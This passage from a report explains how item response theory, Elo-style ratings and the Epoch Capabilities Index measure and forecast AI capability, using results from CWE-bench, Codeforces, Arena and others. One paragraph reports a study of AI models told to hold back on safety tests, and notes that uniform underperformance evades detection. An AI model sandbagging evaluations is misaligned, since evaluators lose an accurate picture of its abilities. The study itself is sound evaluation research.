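In the Rasch model, if all AI models attempt the same tasks, ability depends only on the total number of passes. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, this property justifies treating totals as measurements, and the two-parameter model gives it up to be more realistic. One unit of ability also no longer has the same effect on every task. It multiplies the odds of passing by 1.6 on a task with a discrimination of 0.5 and by 7.4 on one with a discrimination of 2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same formula with whole benchmarks in place of tasks.

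### What the data do not fix

The zero point of the ability scale is a convention, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers often set it at the average ability of the AI models tested. The unit is also a convention, because in the two-parameter model, doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations leaves the predictions unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fix the unit by assuming that abilities have a standard deviation of 1, so it depends on how varied the tested AI models are. Neither convention affects a forecast of when AI will cross a danger threshold, but an ability of 1.5 in one study can't be compared with 1.5 in another unless the studies share tasks or AI models.

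A nonlinear change of scale can also leave every predicted pass rate unchanged while changing the forecast. Suppose we replace each ability θ with a "strength" e^θ and each difficulty b with a "resistance" e^b. Under the Rasch model, the odds of success then equal strength divided by resistance. A's strength is 1, B's is 9 and the resistance of the 256-minute task is 81. The predicted pass rates are the same as before, so no test result could favor one version over the other. But a straight line through the two strengths reaches the danger threshold in 72 months, compared with 8 on the logit scale. A good fit therefore doesn't show that equal steps in ability are equal amounts of progress.

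The Rasch model can't be fitted with a finite difficulty for a task that every AI model fails. It predicts some chance of success at any finite difficulty, so the fit keeps improving as the difficulty rises without limit. Similarly, the difficulty of a task that every AI model passes goes to minus infinity. Researchers can drop such tasks or use a prior to keep the estimates finite, but then the prior largely determines the value. This is a serious gap for forecasts of dangerous capability, because the tasks that would mark a danger threshold are often ones that every current AI model fails.

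### Eleven agents on CWE-bench

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) applied the Rasch model to a test of defensive security work. Each of the 250 tasks is a real open-source program into which the researchers inserted vulnerabilities of one type from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software flaws. An agent, meaning an AI model together with the software that lets it run commands and edit files, has an hour to find and repair them, with no hint of what is wrong or where. An attempt passes only if the researchers' attacks now fail and the program's existing functions still work. Attackers also need to find flaws, so the results are some evidence of offensive skill, though repairing a flaw differs from exploiting it.

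Eleven agents made four attempts at every task, or 11,000 in all. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most, 67.1%, and GLM 5.3 the fewest, 42.0%. The fitted abilities form three tiers.

| Tier | Average pass rate | Predicted success on the task of median difficulty | Ability minus that difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra) | 66% | 77% | 1.2 |
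| Middle (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7) | 56% | 61% | 0.4 |
| Lower (five other agents) | 45% | 42% | −0.3 |

Ranking the agents by Rasch ability necessarily gives the same order as ranking them by pass rate, because every agent attempted every task four times and Rasch ability then depends only on total passes.

The fit also places each task on the same scale as the agents. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate of 67% doesn't show how its successes are spread across tasks. According to the fit, 66 tasks are harder than its ability, so it should pass each of them less than half the time. Refitting to 300 resampled versions of the data gave a 95% interval of 48 to 78 for the number of harder tasks.

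The fit also changes the apparent size of the gaps. On any one task, the top tier leads the lower tier by 1.5 logits, so its odds of success are 4.6 times as high. Converting the two tiers' average pass rates to logits gives a gap of only 0.8. The averages understate the difference because both tiers pass nearly all the easiest tasks and fail nearly all the hardest. Likewise, in the invented example, the averages of A and B are 1.0 logits apart, while their abilities are 2.2 logits apart. A logit computed from a benchmark average is therefore a different unit from a logit on a single task.

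IRT can also compare AI models that attempted different tasks, which pass rates can't do fairly. Collinear AI, the company behind CWE-bench, announced a best score of 47% on an earlier version with 100 tasks. The higher scores on the new version could come from better agents, easier tasks or both. Fitting one IRT model to the results from both versions could separate these explanations if the versions had enough tasks or agents in common.

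Twenty of the 250 tasks went unsolved by every agent, so their exact places on the scale come from the fitting procedure. If the tier abilities are right, 44 straight failures on a task put it, with 95% confidence, at least 2 logits above the top tier, where a top agent would pass it less than about 12% of the time. The failures set no upper limit on difficulty, so if a danger threshold lay among these tasks, the fit would give a minimum distance to it but no maximum. One round of testing also can't show how fast agents are approaching it.

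### One ability or several

Both statistical models assume that a single ability governs success on every task. They also assume that, for an AI model of a given ability, passing one task doesn't change the chance of passing another, and that a task is equally difficult for every AI model.

The CWE-bench results cast some doubt on the first assumption. An agent with more ability should have a better chance on every task, and so should usually solve more tasks at least once in four attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2% of its attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6%, yet DeepSeek's agent solved 184 tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 182. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent, with a mix of passes and failures on 44 tasks, compared with 92 for DeepSeek's agent. Adding a discrimination parameter wouldn't explain this, because discrimination varies by task and not by agent. The best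 agent also varied by type of flaw. Of the ten types, Claude Opus 5.5 led outright on three and GPT-6 Astra on three others.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It gave 1,040 planning questions to 11 open-weight AI models and compared statistical models with one to four abilities. The statistical model that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities whose success probabilities multiply (AIC 20,978, against 21,245 for one ability). Under this model, an AI model with a 10% chance of success on one ability can't exceed 10% overall, however good it is at the other. A version in which strength in one ability made up for weakness in the other did worse than a single ability.

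The first ability was judging which actions are possible and what they lead to, and it rose strongly with model size. The second was working out which situations are reachable at all, and it barely rose. When the researchers gave one AI model a full list of reachable situations, its accuracy on questions about them rose from 57% to 70%, and only its second ability increased. Using two abilities instead of one only slightly improved predictions of held-out answers, from 84.7% correct to 86.1%. The difference is much larger for forecasting, because a trend in a single overall ability would predict steady gains on questions where there were almost none. The largest AI models tested had 27 billion parameters, so stronger ones may not share this weakness.

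*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single ability may dominate in language models because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. The Rasch model, which assumes a single ability, predicts many results well. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page, a fit to 134 systems and 500 programming tasks has an AUC of 0.941 on results left out of the fitting, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail. On the longer tasks of Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, the AUC is 0.845. But AUC overstates how good these fits are. Krsteski and Meyer got 0.715 on their own data even after giving every task the same difficulty, because some agents pass more often than others.

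The most useful compromise may be a statistical model with one general ability and several narrower ones. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to 65 AI models in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. After a new AI model had answered 16 questions, the statistical model predicted its scores on 112 other sets of tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, and did better than a statistical model with a single ability. That is good evidence of a large shared component, but the average error across many tasks is little evidence of how accurate the prediction would be for one dangerous task that depends on a narrow skill. Better data also may not settle what the shared component is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* shows that a general ability and several correlated abilities can produce exactly the same correlations between scores.

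### When tasks are related or difficulty shifts

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that tasks on AI benchmarks may not be independent. For instance, an agent may pass or fail two tasks together because they use the same program. Repeated attempts at one task may not be independent either. If an agent knows a relevant library well, its four attempts at a task will agree more often than its overall ability implies, and treating them as independent overstates the precision of the fit.

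A task can be easier for one AI model than for another if the first saw the solution in training. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, and they test for it by checking whether a question is equally hard for people of equal ability in different groups. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the test to AI models grouped by developer. As another safeguard, CWE-bench has 150 private tasks alongside its 100 public ones. If new agents start to do much better on only the public tasks, leaked solutions are a likely reason.

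An AI model can also hold back on a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed AI models to be unusually cautious during a safety test, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. They detected at least 80% of the runs where the caution applied to only some items, but only 35% of those where it applied to all. In a capability test, an AI model that did somewhat worse on every item would look much like a less able one.

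### Predicting difficulty without running agents

Estimating difficulty from a task's description would help with tasks that are too expensive or dangerous to run, or that no AI model has yet passed. Krsteski and Meyer tried this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They fitted a Rasch model to the results of 497 agents, then predicted each task's difficulty relative to others in its benchmark from features of the text. The most useful single kind of feature measured a small language model's uncertainty about each next word in a written analysis of the task. With all features combined, the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.40, but it fell to 0.23 on benchmarks left out of the training data.

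In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) gave their predictor more information, including the reference solution and the tests that a program must pass. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, its predictions of success had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 without task information and 0.945 with fitted difficulties. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that was not used to train the predictor, the best AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.57 without task information and 0.91 with fitted difficulties. Such predictions can help designers sort draft tasks, but they are too rough to measure how far an unsolved and unfamiliar task exceeds the abilities of current AI models.

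They can also expose faulty tasks. A task that omits necessary information looks like a very hard one in the Rasch fit. Krsteski and Meyer describe a SWE-bench Verified task that OpenAI's auditors had flagged for missing information. Agents passed it only 9% of the time, and it came out 1.4 standard deviations harder than predicted from its text. A task with signs of leaked solutions came out easier than predicted. Faults like these are common, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If some of the hardest tasks on a scale are broken, AI models will appear further from mastering it than they are.

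### Choosing tasks to suit the AI model

Once testers know the tasks' difficulties, they can measure a new AI model with far fewer attempts. Fisher information measures how much an attempt reveals about the model's ability. It equals a²p(1−p), where a is the task's discrimination and p is the model's chance of passing, and for a given discrimination it is highest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, reducing the standard error to half a logit takes 16 attempts at evenly matched tasks, or about 330 attempts at tasks the model passes 1.2% of the time.

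In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built a testing method on this principle. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 AI models. To test a new AI model, their program asks the question that is most informative at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate and repeats until it reaches its question limit. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.

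The researchers tested six AI models at many points during their training and used the results on one benchmark to predict their rank on a related one. With ten questions, the average error was 20.0 places when the questions were chosen at random and 10.1 when they were chosen adaptively. With 500 questions, the error was 9.1 places for random selection and 8.3 for adaptive selection. The method also delayed saturation. Late in one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, had leveled off, but its estimated ability kept rising because the estimate accounts for each question's difficulty.

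Adaptive testing works less well for an AI model stronger than all those used in the fit. The program soon reaches questions that no earlier model answered correctly, and these all share the same maximum difficulty, so it has no good way to choose among them. The stored difficulties are therefore least informative when a new model surpasses its predecessors, which is also when a test for dangerous capability is most useful. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with new results.

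### Does each logit bring harm equally close?

Suppose an attack depends on a task of fixed difficulty, and an AI model gains one logit of ability from one of three starting points.

| Ability minus difficulty, before and after | Success on one attempt | Average attempts per success | Chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.4 to −3.4 | 1.2% to 3.2% | 82 to 31 | practically zero |
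| −1 to 0 | 27% to 50% | 3.7 to 2 | practically zero |
| 2.2 to 3.2 | 90% to 96% | 1.1 to 1.04 | 12% to 45% |

An attacker who can retry freely gains most from the first step, which saves 51 attempts per success. An attacker with a single chance gains most from the middle step. An operation that must complete 20 such tasks in a row without a failure gains most from the last step. So a one-logit gain near the bottom of the scale and a one-logit gain near the top do not generally bring harm closer by the same amount, and which matters more depends on the attack.

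The number of tasks that each gain makes achievable doesn't answer the question either, because that number depends on which tasks the designers chose. If an attack requires one very hard step, mastering a hundred easier ones may add little danger.

To connect ability with harm, researchers would need evidence that scores predict an outcome outside the test, which Stanford AIMS Lab describes as criterion validity. They could look for this evidence in a coding benchmark by checking whether models with higher scores give working programmers more useful help, but an attack that nobody has yet carried out has no record of outcomes to check against.

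## Elo-style ratings from solved and unsolved problems

In a contest, a score should predict who wins, so every new result tests the score. As Lewis notes, being good at chess is almost the same thing as tending to beat other players. Elo-style ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, summarize each competitor's wins and losses in one number. Developers now quote such ratings for AI models, from programming contests and from a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers.

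### From wins to points

The statistical model behind these ratings, known as Bradley–Terry, gives each competitor a positive strength s. The odds that X beats Y are s(X)/s(Y), so a competitor with twice its opponent's strength wins two games for every one it loses. A rating R is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus any constant. It follows that

chance that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(Y) − R(X))/400)).

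A lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning, and a lead of 100 points means about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance. Lewis points out that strength has a true zero, at which a player always loses, but ratings do not. A chess player rated 2800 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1400.

Chess organizers update ratings after play by the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the predicted chance of winning, and K sets how quickly ratings respond. Take K = 32 and a player rated 1500 who meets one rated 1900. E is 1/11, so a win brings 29.1 points and a loss costs 2.9, and the opponent's rating moves equally far the other way. These gains and losses balance only if the weaker player really wins one game in eleven, so repeated updates push ratings toward values that predict results. A given version of an AI model doesn't improve between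 games as a chess player might, so researchers can instead fit all the results at once by maximum likelihood.

### The link to the Rasch model

Two AI models that attempt the same task produce a winner whenever exactly one of them passes. If their attempts are independent, B alone passes with probability p(B) × (1 − p(A)), and A alone passes with probability p(A) × (1 − p(B)). Dividing the first by the second gives

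odds that it was B = [p(B)/(1 − p(B))] / [p(A)/(1 − p(A))].

The ratio of two models' Bradley–Terry strengths equals the ratio of their odds of solving the same task. In the Rasch model, a model with ability θ has odds e^(θ − b) of solving a task of difficulty b, so b cancels and the ratio for models B and A is e^(θ(B) − θ(A)) on every task. Rasch ability is therefore the natural logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength, and one logit is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

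In the four-task example, B passes the 16-minute task and A fails it in 45% of paired attempts, while the reverse happens in 5%. On the 256-minute task, the figures are 9.9% and 1.1%. Both ratios are 9 to 1, which puts B 382 points ahead. But only 11% of paired attempts at the longer task have a winner, compared with 50% at the shorter one, so testers need more than four times as many attempts at the longer task to measure the gap equally well.

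The derivation ignores ties. If testers instead counted each tie as half a win for each side, as chess does, B's average score over the four tasks would be 62%. That corresponds to a lead of only 86 points, and the lead would change with the mix of tasks.

Lewis describes another way to turn a benchmark into a contest, in which each task is an opponent that an AI model beats by passing. Tasks then have ratings too. Setting A's rating at 1000 gives B a rating of 1382 and the four tasks ratings of 618, 1000, 1382 and 1763. The danger threshold, 50% success on the longest task, is 382 points above B. A straight line through the two models' ratings reaches it in 8 months, the same as on the logit scale, because Elo points are rescaled logits.

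### Placing AI models among human programmers

Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests, rates both its contestants and its problems. A contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000. Researchers can use these ratings to convert an AI model's passes and failures into a position among human contestants.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, did this by choosing the rating r that maximizes

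Σ [y ln π + (1 − y) ln(1 − π)] − (r − μ)²/(2σ²).

The sum runs over the problems. For each one, y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and π is the predicted chance of success, 1/(1 + 10^((d − r)/400)), where d is the problem's rating. This is a Rasch fit in which human results have already fixed the difficulties. The last term is a prior centered on a typical rating μ, and this prior keeps r finite. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* still used this method in November 2026.

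The fit corrects for problem difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini-high passed 75% of problems that call for a simple list-scanning technique, which had an average rating of 1777, and 37% of problems that call for a data structure called a segment tree, which had an average rating of 2629. The model's own rating was 1923 on the list-scanning problems and 2495 on the segment tree problems, so it was stronger on the segment tree problems despite its lower pass rate.

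*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) used contest rankings instead. The researchers simulated 12 contests from Codeforces's top division, giving the AI model ten submissions per problem and counting a problem as solved if any submission passed. Contestants earn more points for speed, so for each solved problem the researchers gave the model the median score of the humans who had solved it after the same number of failed submissions. They then found the rating that best explained the model's rank in each contest, and confirmed that the method recovers the known ratings of human contestants.

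*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also used rankings, from 40 contests held from January to July 2025, but allowed eight submissions and subtracted expected penalties for failed ones. *Solvita* (2026) followed the method of the earlier benchmark CodeElo, which inserts the AI model into the official standings and calculates a rating from its rank. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, a product announcement from February 2026, gives a rating but no method. Google also released a comparison table, which appears in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*.

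| AI model | Rating | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | OpenAI |
| o1 | 1673 | OpenAI |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | OpenAI, ten submissions per problem |
| o4-mini-medium | 1793 | Zheng and colleagues, one attempt, no tools |
| o4-mini-medium | 2334 | Zheng and colleagues, ten attempts, no tools |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2352 | Google's table |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2700 to 2850 | *Solvita*, AI model alone |
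| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3000 or more | *Solvita*, with added agent software |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | Google, method not given |

For comparison, Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page puts novices at about 800 and the top human at about 3800.

Test conditions can change a rating as much as a new generation of AI model does. Allowing o4-mini-medium ten attempts instead of one raised its rating by 541 points, more than the 382 points between A and B. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the terminal, which lets a model run its program before submitting it. They also estimate that ignoring the time humans spend typing adds 200 to 300 points. A series of ratings measures the speed of progress only if these conditions stay the same.

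Claude Opus 4.6's ratings in the table differ by at least 348 points even without extra software. Part of that difference may come from leaked solutions. According to the dates in OpenAI's paper, *Solvita*'s contests took place between the end of April and the end of August 2024, well before these AI models came out. *Solvita*, however, describes the contests as later than the models' training data.

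### When human difficulty misleads

These methods assume that a problem is as difficult for an AI model as it is for humans, apart from one overall difference in ability. OpenAI's results include a strict test of this assumption, because o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem before a learned scoring function picked the ten to submit. On one problem rated 2700, 90% of the programs were correct, while on another rated 1700, under 1% were. Taken alone, the first result implies that o3's rating is about 3080, and the second implies about 860. These are extreme cases from a long list, but a model with a single strength still shouldn't do so much better on the harder problem that the two implied ratings differ by more than 2,200 points.

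Zheng and colleagues found that AI models did well on problems that can be solved with standard techniques or methodical derivation and poorly on those that need a fresh observation. O4-mini-high rated above grandmaster level, one of Codeforces's top ranks, in three topics, including combinatorics, but only around 1500 on interactive problems, where the program must exchange messages with the judge. Humans were more consistent across topics. An overall rating therefore depends on which topics the contest setters choose, and it is a poor guide to any one skill that an attack might require.

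Ratings also assume that odds multiply. If Q's odds of beating P are 11 to 1 and R's odds of beating Q are 4 to 3, R's odds of beating P should be nearly 15 to 1. Suppose that on a benchmark of 100 tasks, P always passes tasks 1 to 40, Q passes 1 to 38 and 41 to 62, and R passes 31 to 100. Among tasks that only one of the two passes, Q beats P by 22 to 2 and R beats Q by 40 to 30, matching the odds above. But R beats P by only 60 to 30, or 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds puts R 467 points above P, while comparing R with P directly puts R 120 points above.

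On a fixed set of tasks, the AI model with more passes always wins more of these decisive comparisons, so ratings can at least put the models in a consistent order. This isn't always possible with human votes, because people could prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, and no set of ratings can reproduce that cycle.

Estimates of very large gaps depend heavily on the multiplication rule. The 1,916-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 implies odds of about 62,000 to 1, which nobody could observe in 12 contests. The estimate comes from comparing each model with humans of similar strength and relying on the ratings that connect those humans to one another.

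### Drift, and the end of the human scale

The human pool also changes over time. Zheng and colleagues tracked three unchanged AI models through successive contests and saw all their ratings fall sharply. O4-mini-high dropped from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points to end around 1400. Contest setters may have begun to include problems that exploit the weaknesses of current AI models, to deter contestants from cheating with them. Contest styles may also have shifted for other reasons. An AI model released after the drop would need to be about 400 points better than o4-mini-high to match the older model's peak rating.

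A model's rating also depends on the type of contest. O4-mini-high was rated 2235 in Codeforces's educational rounds, which favor textbook methods, and 1840 in contests open to all levels.

By 2026 the larger difficulty was that too few humans were stronger than the AI systems being rated. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, a contest for the world's best competitive programmers, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division. It scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division.

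A similar result came from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a Nemotron system scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The top human scored 498.27.

An AI model that beats every human in every contest has no finite maximum-likelihood rating, just as a task that every AI model fails has no finite difficulty. In both cases, the results set only a lower limit. Twelve straight wins over the best human show, with 95% confidence, that the AI model is at least 219 points stronger, but leads of 300 and 3,000 points are both consistent with that record.

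Harder problems can help for a while. OpenAI's system took about three hours to solve one of the AtCoder problems and longer to solve another, and its failed attempts show that the contest still tested it. A member of OpenAI's team told viewers that the system could not have solved most of the set six months earlier. Once AI models solve everything quickly, though, contests between them produce few losers. This has already happened in computer chess, where, according to Lewis, the best engines almost always draw from the normal starting position, so tournaments begin from positions that favor one side.

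### The Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and picks the more helpful one. The leaderboard converts these choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Developers cite the ratings prominently. For example, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced a score of 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. With that score, Gemini 3 Pro is predicted to win 57% of votes against an AI model rated 1451.

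Arena ratings use the same mathematics as contest ratings, but each result is a voter's choice between two answers. Nobody checks whether either answer is correct, so one can win when both are right or both are wrong. A voter who asks a hard technical question may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. A model may also lose a vote by refusing a harmful request that it has the knowledge to answer. A rise in Arena score therefore shows that people like the model's answers more, but it is weak evidence about success on any dangerous task. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* adds that developers can fit their models too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

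*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of an AI model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. The paper argued that picking the best of several scores violates the Bradley–Terry assumption that results are an unbiased sample. In its simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted versions to the real site and found that picking the best score gave an advantage even when the versions were identical.

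The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Some of that spread could come from real differences between versions, in which case a developer that tests ten and releases the best one does release a better product. Only the part of the gain due to luck is illusory, though that is the entire gain if the versions are identical.

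LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness and said that any developer was welcome to submit more AI models for testing. Equal access would address the complaint about favoritism, but the best of many noisy scores would still be too high on average. Collecting fresh votes on the released version would remove that bias, as long as the private votes didn't count toward its published score. If developers test more versions over time, the resulting rise in scores could look like faster improvement.

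### A constant gap and an approaching threshold

Head-to-head results contain no information about how hard the tasks were, because the difficulty cancels. This is convenient for comparing two AI models, but it means their ratings can stay the same while both improve. Suppose in the invented example that two companies release AI models every eight months. The leader releases B on the day its rival releases A, C when the rival matches B, and D when the rival matches C.

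| Month | Leader's success on the 256-minute task | Rival's success | Leader's rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.2% | 382 points |
| 8 | 50% | 10% | 382 points |
| 16 | 90% | 50% | 382 points |

Both companies cross the danger threshold within 16 months, and the gap between them never changes. A leaderboard that lists only their current AI models and fixes the average at 1000 will show 1191 and 809 on all three dates. The Elo update rule has the same weakness. Each game moves points from one player to the other, so the average in a closed pool stays the same even if every player improves.

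One remedy is to keep old AI models in the pool as fixed opponents. Unlike a human contestant, an archived copy of A will be exactly as strong in ten years. D would lead it by 1,145 points, so the rise would be visible. But A would win only one in 730 decisive comparisons against D, so testers would have to measure the gap through B and C, adding the errors of each step. They would also still need to know how far the dangerous task lies above A, which comparisons between AI models can't show.

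A fixed problem with its own rating provides that link. If testers keep the 256-minute task at 1763, the leader's ratings of 1382, 1763 and 2145 show that it approached, reached and then passed the threshold. Human competitors can serve the same purpose while some of them are still stronger than the AI models. METR's scale uses the time humans need for a task instead of their chance of solving it.

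Some dangers depend on relative strength. When attackers and defenders both use AI, the chance of a break-in may depend mostly on the gap between them, so equal progress on both sides might not change it. But growing a pathogen does not get harder as AI models improve, so a rating for that danger needs a fixed point outside the pool.

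## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the measurement of acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses benchmarks as its fixed points. An AI model from 2023 and one from 2026 have few useful tests in common, because the older one fails nearly everything on current benchmarks and the newer one passes nearly everything on old ones. Epoch AI uses the models released between them to place both on one scale. Researchers use this scale to measure several years of AI progress in a single unit and study whether it is speeding up. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

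### Joining benchmarks through shared AI models

The index applies the two-parameter formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a logit into a probability, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

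Suppose that in the invented example an old benchmark contains only 16-minute tasks and a new one only 256-minute tasks. Model A took only the old benchmark and scored 50%. Model B scored 90% on the old benchmark and 10% on the new one. Model C, B's successor, took only the new benchmark and scored 50%. If both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1, B is 2.2 above A on the old benchmark and C is 2.2 above B on the new one. C is therefore 4.4 above A, although they took no benchmark in common.

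That figure depends entirely on B. If B had scored 5% on the new benchmark instead of 10%, the successor's lead over A would be 5.1. One shared AI model is also not enough to check whether the new benchmark's discrimination is 1. If it is 0.5, the same 2.2 logits amount to 4.4 units of capability and the total lead is 6.6. A second shared AI model makes the check possible. The gap between two AI models in logits is α times their gap in capability, so dividing their logit gap on one benchmark by their logit gap on the other gives the ratio of the two discriminations. More shared AI models help average out errors.

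For this reason *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the method, excluded AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The remaining data covered 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination by finding the values that bring predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

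The zero point and unit of the scale are set by convention, as in item response theory. The paper gave WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI notes that these two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and that the interval around any other AI model's score describes its position relative to them. On this scale, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a discrimination of 0.21, so an AI model must gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, is equally difficult but has a discrimination of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. WeirdML therefore separates AI models over a wider range of ability than ARC-AGI, but less sharply near its own difficulty.

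Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about capability, so the current index includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Most AI models score near zero on new benchmarks, and according to the paper, the fit probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If so, a danger threshold based on such a benchmark would look further away than it is.

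### What benchmark averages leave out

The paper used average scores because task-by-task results are unavailable for many benchmarks. As a result, the index depends on how designers group tasks into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the answers stay the same.

Averages can also make steady progress look like it is accelerating. On the four-task test in the invented example, A, B and their next two successors average 37.8%, 62.2%, 84.7% and 97.2%. Each model is exactly 2.2 logits more able than the one before, but the logits of those averages rise by 1.0, then 1.2, then 1.8. Anyone who estimated capability from this one benchmark using a single S-shaped curve would conclude that progress had sped up by about 80%.

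This happens because averages over easy and hard tasks understate gaps in ability, as they did on CWE-bench, but by different amounts across the range. The effect fades near the top, where only the hardest task still matters. Where scores are close to zero, the distortion reverses and steady progress seems to slow down.

Combining many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this error. Fitting scores instead of logits also helps, because the difference between 97% and 99% then has very little effect on the fit. The risk is greater when the best AI models score near the maximum on most benchmarks at once.

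### Growth, forecasts and false alarms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year on its scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), counting only AI models that set a new record on release. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 at its high setting (2.65). The ten best AI models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is a little over four months of progress at that rate.

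A straight line through these records reaches 4.4 in October 2028. To interpret that number, the researchers related capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The two were closely correlated (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the forecast corresponded to tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval doesn't allow for a change in the trend. A line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI later estimated that the published index grew by 14 points a year from the first reasoning models onward, compared with 6 for other AI models.

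The paper also estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It assumed that capability equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of the algorithms. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading AI models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor is very uncertain, with estimates from 1 to 50. But if the central figure is right, two years after one company has enough compute to cross a danger threshold, others could do so with about a thirty-sixth as much.

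To test how soon the index would reveal an acceleration, the researchers generated artificial benchmark scores in which capability suddenly began to rise twice as fast. They fitted two joined straight lines to the leading AI models' estimated capabilities, using a computer to find where the lines should meet. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

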